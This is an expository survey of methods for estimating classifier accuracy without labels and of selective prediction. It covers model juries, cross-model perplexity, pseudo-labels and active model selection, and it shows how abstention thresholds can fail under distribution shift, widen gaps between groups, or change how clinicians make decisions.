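Suppose 20 percent of patients are sick, so $b = -0.6$, and a classifier with $v = 0.48$ marks 42 percent of patients as sick, so $\mu = -0.16$. Its sensitivity is $\tfrac12(1 - 0.16 + 0.96) = 0.9$ and its specificity is $\tfrac12(1 + 0.16 + 0.24) = 0.7$. If nobody knows how common the disease is, Jaffe and colleagues estimate $b$ from the joint covariances of three classifiers at a time. The errors of all these estimates shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases. The method still assumes that the classifiers err independently among cases of the same class, and a group of unusually hard scans is enough to violate this assumption.

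*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses logical constraints between categories in addition to agreement between classifiers. The classifiers decide whether a noun phrase belongs to a category such as "city" or "animal". Nothing is both, so if one classifier calls a phrase a city and another calls it an animal, at least one of them is wrong. Similarly, anything in the category "cat" must also be in "animal". The method turns these constraints into weighted logical rules and finds the error rates and true categories that violate the rules least.

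This can expose errors that agreement hides. If every city classifier labels "leopard" a city, their agreement makes them look right, but the outputs of reliable animal classifiers would contradict theirs. The constraints can also rule out the solution in which every classifier is worse than chance. On four datasets, the estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracies. No such constraints are available when the only question is whether a patient has one disease.

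### Accepting only the cases on which models agree

Agreement can also serve as a confidence score. If we accept a case only when enough models give the same answer, each agreement threshold gives one coverage and one selective accuracy. The resulting accuracy-coverage curve has few points, because a panel of four models has at most four levels of agreement and many cases tie at each level.

If the classifiers with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 make independent errors, they agree on 74 percent of cases and are both right on 72 percent of all cases, so selective accuracy is 72/74, or 97.3 percent. If they share errors as above, they agree on 86 percent and are both right on 78 percent, so selective accuracy is 90.7 percent, hardly better than the first classifier alone. Calculating it from the estimated accuracies of 0.99 and 0.87, and assuming independence, would give 99.8 percent.

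Accepting only the cases where two models agree leaves just the errors that both make. With two classes, the models' errors on the accepted cases are therefore perfectly dependent. The agreement equation is useless on these cases because every pair of models agrees on all of them, so the estimated accuracy is always 1.

Thresholding one model's own confidence can cause a milder version of this problem. Confident wrong predictions often come from misleading inputs, such as images with unusual backgrounds, which may mislead the other models too. The models' errors could therefore be roughly independent over all cases but not at low coverage.

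### Language-model juries

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested agreement as a confidence score on several benchmarks. Four language models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solved every problem once without seeing the others' work, and the panel gave the most common answer. Some of the results were:

| Benchmark | Accuracy on all problems | All four agree: coverage | All four agree: accuracy | At least three agree: coverage | At least three agree: accuracy |
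|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 71.8% | 88.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 50.0% | 100% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% | 31.3% | 69.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% | 77.7% | 55.9% |

Agreement is an excellent guide to ranking models on the first three benchmarks, which are all mathematics, but a mediocre one on GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (many subjects).

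The figure for GPQA comes from only 26 problems, 6 of which the unanimous panel got wrong. Liu checked those six and found that two of the answers were right but worded differently from the answer key, so the accuracy should be 22 out of 26, or 84.6 percent. On each of the other four, the models made the same mistake for the same reason. For example, on one problem all four models gave an enthalpy per mole where the key had it per gram.

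The grading may have other problems. GPQA is a multiple-choice test and Liu reports matching answers by letter, but the quoted answers are free text. Requiring their wording to match exactly would lower both the panel's accuracy and its rate of agreement.

Liu uses the term "shared-error floor" for the share of all problems on which the panel agrees on a wrong answer. This is the generalized risk at the unanimous operating point. On GPQA it is 3 percent, but dividing by the coverage of 13.1 percent gives a selective risk of 23 percent.

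A simple model of the floor uses the average accuracy $a$, the correlation $\rho$ between two models' errors, and the probability $s$ that a wrong model gives the most popular wrong answer. If difficulty varies from problem to problem according to a beta distribution, the floor for $M$ models is

$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac1\rho - 1.$$

The product is the probability that all the models are wrong. For four models with 80 percent accuracy and independent errors, it would be 0.0016. Liu measured an average correlation of 0.47 between models from different developers, which raises the product to 0.064, 40 times as high. The example with agreement of 0.86 is therefore realistic, since its shared errors have a correlation of 0.5. The jury is less likely to agree on a wrong answer in mathematics because wrong answers vary. With $s = 0.5$ the floor falls to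 0.004, but on a two-option question every wrong model gives the same answer, so the floor stays at 0.064.

The full version of the model, which allows for several popular wrong answers, predicted the panel's accuracy at full coverage to within 2.8 percentage points on average over seven benchmarks. The jury needs no labels, but this prediction does, because calculating $a$, $\rho$ and $s$ requires knowing which answers are right. Liu estimates that a few hundred labelled problems are enough.

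On AIME 2024, panels of repeated samples from a single model were 12.5 to 16.7 points less accurate than equally large panels of different models. The repeated samples' errors had a correlation of 0.68. But agreement among repeated samples was better at separating the panel's wrong answers from its right ones, with a failure AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 higher. Both differences are uncertain because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

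### How surprising another model finds the answer

A jury is expensive because every member has to write out a solution. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read the first model's answer instead, which takes one pass and no writing. If the answer has $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) and the second model gives token $t$ a probability $p_t$, the cross-model perplexity is

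$$\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\Big).$$

A high value means that the second model assigns the answer a low probability. The measure is meant to catch the first model's confident errors, which don't show up in that model's own entropy.

The tests used open models with at most 8 billion parameters. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, cross-model perplexity averaged a failure AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. The advantage was smaller on grade-school mathematics (0.62 against 0.58). On trivia questions without a supporting text, the model's own entropy was better (0.78 against 0.75).

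The method failed when both models lacked the same knowledge. Qwen and Mistral answered trivia questions about equally well. When Qwen was used to score Mistral's answers, cross-model perplexity predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than chance, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy.

Gorbett and Jana also tested plain agreement, where the second model writes its own answer and they check whether the two answers match. Over model pairs whose accuracies differed by more than 5 points, agreement had a failure AUROC of 0.90 on grade-school mathematics, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. On MMLU, perplexity did almost as well as agreement (0.75 compared with 0.76) and takes less compute.

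These results concern ranking one model's answers. Ranking several models by the probability that the same second model assigns to their answers would be risky, because a model could score well by phrasing its answers the way the second model does. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that the measure can penalise a right answer that is worded unexpectedly.

### Using the pool's answers as labels

Another approach is to make substitute labels from the models' own answers and then evaluate each model as usual. Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, compared several ways of doing this for ten classifiers that judged whether documents were relevant to a search:

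- **Majority vote.** The label is the answer that most classifiers gave.
- **Expectation maximization.** The method alternates between estimating the labels and estimating each classifier's error rates, until the estimates settle. Classifiers with low estimated error rates count for more.
- **Sampling.** Each document gets the label of a randomly chosen classifier. The method scores all the classifiers against these labels, repeats this 1,000 times and averages the scores.

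They tested two of these methods on 1,000 documents with expert labels. For accuracy, the correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.92 with sampling and 0.91 with expectation maximization. The rank correlations were lower, at 0.79 and 0.69, and the methods put 13 and 16 percent of pairs of models in the wrong order.

The high score correlations are due in large part to one very bad classifier, which had an accuracy of 0.37 while the others ranged from 0.53 to 0.70. Almost any method would detect it. The top five classifiers were within 2 points of one another, and someone choosing a model would want to separate these. Specificity had no such outlier, and its rank correlations were only about 0.3.

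Substitute labels favour models that resemble the pool. Suppose four of five two-class models are wrong on the same 20 percent of cases, while the fifth is wrong on a different 5 percent. The majority label always matches the four, so they score 100 percent. The fifth disagrees with it on 25 percent of cases and scores 75 percent, although its true accuracy is 95 percent and theirs is 80. Jung and Lease mention earlier studies that raised the same concern, where the best systems were the hardest to evaluate because no other system matched the answers that only they got right. In Jung and Lease's data, expectation maximization ranked the classifier with the best precision fourth.

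The bias could be even worse for the AURC, which gives confident errors the most weight. When the fifth model is confident and right about a case that the others get wrong, the substitute label makes its answer count as a confident error.

### Knowing which cases belong together

Even when the labels are unknown, it can be clear that certain cases share one. Malware analysts can take hours to identify the family of a single malicious file, but they can easily group files with nearly identical structure. *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation* (Joyce, Raff and Nicholas, 2021) uses such groups to put an upper bound on a classifier's accuracy.

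If ten files belong to the same unknown family and a classifier assigns seven to one family and three to another, at most seven of its answers are right. Suppose there are two more groups of five files each, and the classifier assigns all five files in one group to the same family and four of the five in the other. Its accuracy on the 20 files is at most $(7+5+4)/20$, or 80 percent. If up to $\hat\epsilon$ of the $m$ files might be in the wrong group, the bound rises by $\hat\epsilon/m$. Joyce and colleagues suggest allowing for grouping errors in 1 percent of files when the groups are based on a common fingerprint of Windows program files.

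A higher upper bound doesn't prove that a model is better, because its accuracy may still be lower. For example, a classifier that assigns every file to the same family gets a bound of 100 percent. Joyce and colleagues therefore recommend comparing bounds only between similar models, such as two versions of one program, and only after checking that scrambling a model's answers lowers its bound.

We could calculate the same bound for the accepted cases at any threshold, since files from one group still share a family after some of them are rejected. At low coverage, however, many groups would shrink to a single file, which gives us no information.

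### Adding a few true labels

Even 20 true labels can help a lot if they are combined with the agreement between models. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, do this in three steps:

1. Treat each case as a point whose coordinates are the scores that all the classifiers give it.
2. Estimate how the points of each class are distributed. Labelled cases count fully towards their own class, and unlabelled ones count towards each class in proportion to its estimated probability.
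3. Draw a label for each unlabelled case from these probabilities, calculate the metric, and average over many draws.

Suppose three classifiers put a patient's probability of being sick at 0.95, 0.10 and 0.15. If most patients with similar scores from all three are healthy, the first classifier's confident answer counts as wrong in most draws. The method uses the full pattern of scores, so the classifiers' errors don't have to be independent. However, the unlabelled cases must come from the same population as the labelled ones.

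The tests covered hospital records, toxic comments, molecules and short texts. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, the average errors on the two-class tasks, in percentage points, were:

| Metric | This method | Next best method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Calibration error | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| AUC (ranking of positive above negative cases) | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 8.5 | 10.2 |

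For accuracy, the error was 5.6 times smaller than with the 20 labels alone. It was 3.0 times smaller with 50 labels and 1.6 times smaller with 100, so the method is most useful when labels are very scarce. Even an average error of 1.5 points is too large to tell apart models as close as the five best in the document task.

If the aim is only to find the best model, we can do better by choosing which cases to label. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called CODA. It uses the models' combined answers as provisional labels to make an initial estimate of how often each model confuses each class with each other class. From these estimates it calculates the probability that each model is the most accurate. It then selects the case whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best. A person labels that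 case, and CODA updates its estimates and repeats the process.

Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks with pools of 9 to 240 models. In more than half the tasks, it found a model within one percentage point of the best after fewer than 25 labels, and in more than 80 percent it needed fewer than 100. They also added up how far the chosen model fell short of the best after each of the first 100 labels. CODA had the lowest total on 18 tasks.

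CODA did very badly on two other datasets. Its total shortfall was 6.1 times that of random labelling on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment, and 2.3 times on a set of online comments. In both, one class was much more common than the other, but CODA assumed a more even balance. On CoLA, its final choice was a model that gave the same answer to every sentence. A small random sample of labels would reveal such an imbalance.

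### From overall accuracy to whole curves

Most of these methods estimate performance at full coverage:

| Method | What the study estimated or tested |
|---|---|
| Covariances | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Logical constraints | Error rates |
| Language-model jury | Accuracy at each level of agreement |
| Cross-model perplexity | Failure AUROC, and accuracy in each fifth of the ranking |
| Substitute labels | Accuracy, precision, recall and specificity |
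| Groups with a shared label | Bounds on precision and recall |
| Score distributions with a few labels | Accuracy, calibration error and two areas for ranking classes |
| CODA | Accuracy |

Only Liu tested a whole accuracy-coverage curve, and it was for a panel. None of the studies tested whether its method can rank several models correctly by AURC.

The method of Shanmugam and colleagues would be the easiest to extend, because each set of sampled labels gives every model a complete curve, and these curves can be averaged. Its errors were larger for the two ranking areas than for accuracy, which suggests that the AURC would also be harder to estimate than accuracy.

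CODA would need more changes. When two models give the same answer to a case, its true label can't affect the difference between their accuracies, so labelling it doesn't help to compare them on accuracy. The label can still affect the difference in AURC. If both models are wrong on a case that one ranks first and the other ranks last, the error adds far more to the AURC of the model that ranks it first.

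The cases CODA picks are also not a random sample, so a curve drawn from them alone would be misleading. A team could use CODA to narrow a large pool of models to two or three candidates, then label a fresh random sample, draw each candidate's curve from it and compare the curves with a paired bootstrap.

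## When a good curve does not carry over to use

An accuracy-coverage curve can be correct for its test set and still mislead the people who rely on it. The cases may change after the test, the average may hide a group for which the model does badly, or the people who receive the cases the model declines to answer may handle them worse than expected.

### Malware that changes every month

Android malware changes quickly, which makes it a hard test of whether a confidence score keeps working. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* used 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, with about nine harmless apps for every malicious one. The detectors were first trained on the apps from 2021. Each month afterward, they classified the new apps and were then given the true labels of 400 that they had scored as uncertain.

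The paper calculated a separate E-AURC for each of the 30 months from July 2022 and averaged them, so it never ranked apps from different months against each other. It also set a threshold at the start of each month, using the unlabelled scores of the previous six months, to withhold about 400 apps. Some of the results were:

| Detector and confidence score | F1, all apps | E-AURC × 100 | F1, accepted apps | Failure AUROC, first and last six months |
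|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 43.5% | 5.41 | 43.6% | 0.74, 0.62 |
| DeepDrebin, top-class probability | 38.5% | 4.53 | 31.1% | 0.72, 0.65 |
| HCC, top-class probability | 39.1% | 5.36 | 25.8% | 0.64, 0.65 |
| HCC, comparison with similar labelled apps | 39.1% | 7.12 | 43.2% | 0.62, 0.48 |

DRMD had the best F1 over all apps, but DeepDrebin had the best E-AURC. The two HCC rows use the same predictions and differ only in the confidence score. Of those two scores, the top-class probability had a much better E-AURC but a much worse F1 on the accepted apps. Withholding predictions on uncertain apps lowered F1 for nine of the 16 combinations of detector and score.

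Withholding predictions can lower a detector's F1 even when it reduces the error rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 apps are malware, and a detector flags 50 apps, 40 of them correctly. With 10 false alarms and 60 misses, its error rate is 7 percent and its F1 is 0.53. It then withholds predictions on 100 apps: 20 correct detections, 5 false alarms, 20 misses and 55 harmless apps that it had classified correctly. The error rate on the remaining 900 falls to 5 percent, but F1 falls to 0.47 because the detector has withheld half of its correct detections and only a third of its misses. The risk-coverage curve shows only the lower error rate. Analysts may still catch the withheld malware, so a lower F1 on accepted apps doesn't prove that the whole system does worse.

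The failure AUROC fell over time for 13 of the 16 combinations. DeepDrebin's share of withheld apps stayed steady relative to its target, so monitoring that share would not have revealed the decline. On another dataset, AndroZoo, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month with 50 new labels a month, while its failure AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46.

To detect this kind of decline, a team needs to label a small random sample of accepted apps every month. The labels used for retraining can't serve this purpose because they come from the apps the model is least certain about.

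### A fixed threshold on altered images

A threshold's statistical guarantee can also fail if the data change. Gogulapati chose thresholds with an upper bound of 5 percent on the error rate of accepted CIFAR-10 images. With a threshold on entropy, the classifier accepted 71 percent of test images when the threshold was set from 250 labelled images, and 85 percent when it was set from 1,000. With the larger set, it misclassified only 2.05 percent of the images it accepted.

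When images were accepted by their distance from the class average, no threshold met the limit with 250 images. The procedure divides its 5 percent chance of failure among 315 candidate rules, so even a rule that makes no errors needs at least 171 accepted images to qualify. The ShiftGuard experiments used only clean images, and Gogulapati states that the guarantee does not extend to shifted data.

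*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) shows what can happen to a fixed threshold on altered images. It used conformal prediction, with thresholds set on clean ImageNet photographs. An empty set of classes amounts to withholding an answer. From the published rates, we can calculate how often the non-empty sets contained the true class:

| Alteration | Severity (1 to 5) | Empty sets | Non-empty sets with the true class |
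|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 6% | 90% |
| Fog | 3 | 14% | 73% |
| Elastic distortion | 5 | 16% | 32% |
| Defocus blur | 5 | 50% | 46% |
| Contrast | 5 | 76% | 22% |

Fog and elastic distortion produced almost the same share of empty sets, but the answers were right more than twice as often under fog. Under the contrast change, the system withheld three quarters of its answers, and most of the rest were still wrong.

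Other systems respond with larger sets. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026), the average set grew to between 146 and 271 classes under the strongest noise, depending on the model. For one model, SigLIP, only 53 percent of the sets contained the true class, against a target of 90 percent. Counting empty sets would probably not reveal this failure, but the size of the sets makes it obvious.

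Shift can also widen the gap between a model's curve and the perfect-ordering curve. According to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, closing that part of the gap requires training methods designed for shifted data. Before deployment, a team should apply its fixed threshold to labelled cases from other hospitals, cameras or months, and report coverage and selective accuracy for each source. Choosing a new threshold for each source would hide any failure of the original one.

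### When withholding widens the gap between groups

A threshold can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy for one group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets with misleading shortcuts. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead and miss patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

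We can see the mechanism by giving each prediction a margin, which is its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. A threshold $\tau$ withholds every prediction with a margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Suppose 90 percent of cases belong to a large group whose margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 1. The rest belong to a small group with a mean of −0.25, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1 then has these effects:

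| | Accuracy at full coverage | Selective accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 84.1% | 95.6% | 52.3% |
| Small group | 40.1% | 31.8% | 33.2% |
| Everyone | 79.7% | 91.4% | 50.4% |

The small group's accuracy falls because the model is wrong about that group more often when it is confident. If the small group's mean were 0.25, its accuracy would rise from 59.9 to 68.2 percent, but the gap between the groups would still widen from 24 to 27 points. Jones and colleagues prove that, for bell curves and other symmetric margin distributions with a suitable shape, raising the threshold increases accuracy if accuracy starts above 50 percent and decreases it if accuracy starts below.

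In one set of experiments, withholding predictions raised average accuracy on all five datasets. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs, accuracy fell for the group that already had the lowest accuracy. On MultiNLI, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the worst group improved from 65 to 75 percent at half coverage, while the next worst improved from 77 to 95 percent. Results for the worst groups on the other three datasets were mixed.

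Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a group-agnostic reference, which keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers as the real classifier but chooses them at random, regardless of group. In the example above, the reference would keep 58 percent of the right answers and 21 percent of the wrong ones, giving the small group an accuracy of 65 percent instead of 32. The real classifiers also did substantially worse than this reference on their worst groups. The reference requires true labels, so it is useful only for comparison.

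Training with group DRO, which uses group labels to bring the groups' accuracies closer together, can reduce the problem. With this method, withholding predictions improved accuracy for every group. But developers don't always have group labels, and they may not know which groups to look for. Jones and colleagues chose datasets with known shortcuts, so their results don't show how common the effect is elsewhere. Anyone with group labels for the test set can check for the effect by plotting both coverage and selective accuracy for each group.

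### Serious cases among the accepted answers

The same check is important for classes. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, graded diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, treating two of the four grades as serious because they require treatment. For each coverage, they measured the share of accepted serious cases that the network wrongly called safe. The table gives this miss rate for several confidence scores:

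| Score used to withhold cases | Average over all coverages | At 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 0.639 | 0.439 |
| Entropy | 0.604 | 0.401 |
| Disagreement over all grades | 0.436 | 0.339 |
| Disagreement over serious grades | 0.285 | 0.302 |

With the top-class probability, accepting fewer cases eventually raised the miss rate. The overall average of 0.639 means that even if the network had missed every serious case at coverages above 80 percent, its miss rate averaged at least 0.55 at lower coverages. The miss rate probably rose because the network is often unsure when it correctly recognises serious disease, so the threshold withholds those cases and keeps the serious ones it confidently calls safe.

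The last two scores come from running the network 30 times with randomly drawn parameters. For grade $k$, the disagreement is

$$C_k = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_k)}{2\,\bar p_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of that grade in one run and $\bar p_k$ is its average. Dividing by the average keeps the score from overlooking rare grades. If a grade has an average probability of 0.06, its variance can't exceed $0.06 \times 0.94$, or about 0.056, however much the runs disagree. The last row uses the larger $C_k$ of the two serious grades.

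Its advantage did not hold when the random runs were produced instead by switching off parts of the network at random. Its average miss rate was then 0.419, about the same as the 0.425 for disagreement over all grades. The best score, with a miss rate of 0.197, was based on whether runs moved probability between a safe grade and a serious one.

A low miss rate is also not enough, because a network could achieve one by withholding predictions on nearly all serious cases, which might overwhelm the doctors who have to review them. The plot also needs to show the coverage of each class.

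### Rare diseases and two different decisions

A pooled curve can also make the wrong system look better if some kinds of case are much harder than others. Jiang and colleagues compared how often diagnosis systems ranked the right disease first. They called a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than about one person in 100,000.

| System | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
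| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Exomiser, symptoms only | 21.2% | 13.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues' symptom-matching program | 31.4% | 25.6% |

Llama beats the symptom-matching program on the less rare diseases but does far worse on the ultra-rare ones. No confidence score could fix this, because the perfect-ordering formula limits Llama's selective accuracy on ultra-rare diseases to $0.046/0.1$, or 46 percent, even if it answers only a tenth of those cases. The program's 25.6 percent is uncertain because some patient records and disease profiles come from the same publications. A stricter control for this overlap lowered it to 5.2 percent.

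The best confidence score depends on what the user wants to know. Exomiser was 29.0 percent accurate on the tenth of ultra-rare cases with the largest margin between its top two suggestions. Its top score was of little use for selecting cases because so many had the same score. But the margin only helps to judge whether the first suggestion is right, and may be a poor guide to whether the right answer is on the list at all.

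Suppose a search program scores its two best documents 9.0 and 8.9 for one question, and 4.0 and 2.0 for another. The margin between the two scores is larger for the second question, where one document clearly stands out. But if high scores mean that the collection covers the subject, a relevant document is more likely to exist for the first.

Jiang and colleagues found this pattern when they searched scientific abstracts for evidence about claims. The margin was better than the top score at predicting whether the first abstract was relevant (AUROC 0.836 against 0.764). After they removed part of the collection, the margin was the worst of three scores at predicting whether any relevant abstract was left. They also prove that users can't tell from unlabelled scores alone whether switching to the margin will help, so users need labelled cases for the decision they face.

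Using the margin, the symptom-matching program marked no suggestions as trustworthy for the 217 patients with only one or two recorded symptoms, but it did so for 24.6 percent of those with more than 15. It was still right about 19.4 percent of the patients with the fewest symptoms, not far below the 24.0 percent for patients with eight to eleven. Because the margin grows with the number of recorded symptoms, a patient at a first appointment may have no chance of getting a suggestion marked as trustworthy.

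### Inputs outside the training classes

Some inputs belong to none of the classes a model was trained on. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) use one score to detect these unfamiliar inputs and another to judge whether the predicted class is right. The system accepts an input only if both scores exceed their thresholds, and any unfamiliar input it accepts counts as an error.

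Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage. Li, Sha and colleagues propose a measure, DS-AURC, that takes the pair with the lowest selective risk at each coverage and finds the area under the resulting curve. They describe this as an optimistic bound. Finding the best pair requires the test labels, which nobody has when setting thresholds for new inputs.

Adding a second score can never make DS-AURC worse, even if the score is random. At 70 percent coverage, model A gives seven answers, and the one at rank 5 is wrong. Suppose a random second score ranks that error below the other seven of A's first eight predictions, which has a one in eight chance of happening. We can then accept those seven and get a selective accuracy of 1, but the random score would not help on new cases.

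An experiment on CIFAR-100 shows how much performance the search for the best thresholds can add. The researchers chose thresholds using photographs from CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar inputs, then tested them with handwritten digits instead. F1 here rewards accepting correct answers while rejecting wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs:

| Scores used | F1, thresholds from validation data | F1, best thresholds for the test data |
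|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| Familiarity only | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Using both scores still beat the better single score when the thresholds were chosen in advance, but by only 1.1 points. The same pair of thresholds had reached 33.2 on the validation data, so neither that result nor the best possible result on the test data was a good forecast of how well preset thresholds would do.

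The result also depends on how many unfamiliar inputs arrive. Suppose a system accepts 900 familiar inputs, gets 45 of them wrong, and also accepts a tenth of the unfamiliar inputs, all of which count as errors. The error rate among accepted inputs is about 6 percent if 100 unfamiliar inputs arrive and 14.5 percent if 1,000 do. DS-AURC measures coverage only over familiar inputs, so it doesn't show how many inputs people would have to review in total. A realistic test would fix both thresholds in advance and then try several kinds and proportions of unfamiliar input.

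### What doctors do when the model abstains

Many evaluations assume that people handle a withheld case as they would if there were no model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this with 259 clinicians. Each assessed nine patients with acute respiratory failure, judging whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was contributing. The clinicians saw no AI predictions for the first three patients. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned them to see either all of the model's predictions or only some, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest.

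The researchers chose the hidden predictions by hand. There were 28, and the model's average accuracy on them was only 10 percent. For those 28 judgments, the clinicians' results were:

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Conditions missed when present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions diagnosed when absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
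| Treatment accuracy | 64% | 53% | 58% |

Withholding the bad predictions brought diagnostic accuracy almost back to its level without AI, but the clinicians' errors shifted towards missed conditions. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, though the rise in missed diagnoses, from 39 to 46 percent, was not.

The clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had to answer a question about what deferral meant correctly before continuing. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still on the screen drew attention to the other conditions. Clinicians always reviewed the patients without AI first, so fatigue or practice could have contributed to the difference from that baseline. An online survey also puts less pressure on clinicians than a real ward.

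The shift could matter even when overall accuracy hardly changes. Suppose the condition is present in half of the withheld judgments, and a false diagnosis counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed condition as 5. With the rates in the table, the average harm per withheld judgment is 1.11 units without AI and 1.26 after the model abstains, an increase of 13 percent. If both errors are equally harmful, the increase is less than 2 percent.

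A hospital that uses the error rates of doctors working without AI to estimate the harm of withholding predictions could underestimate that harm, set its confidence threshold too high and withhold predictions in too many cases. It should instead measure the error rates of doctors who know that the model has abstained, and count missed conditions separately from false diagnoses.
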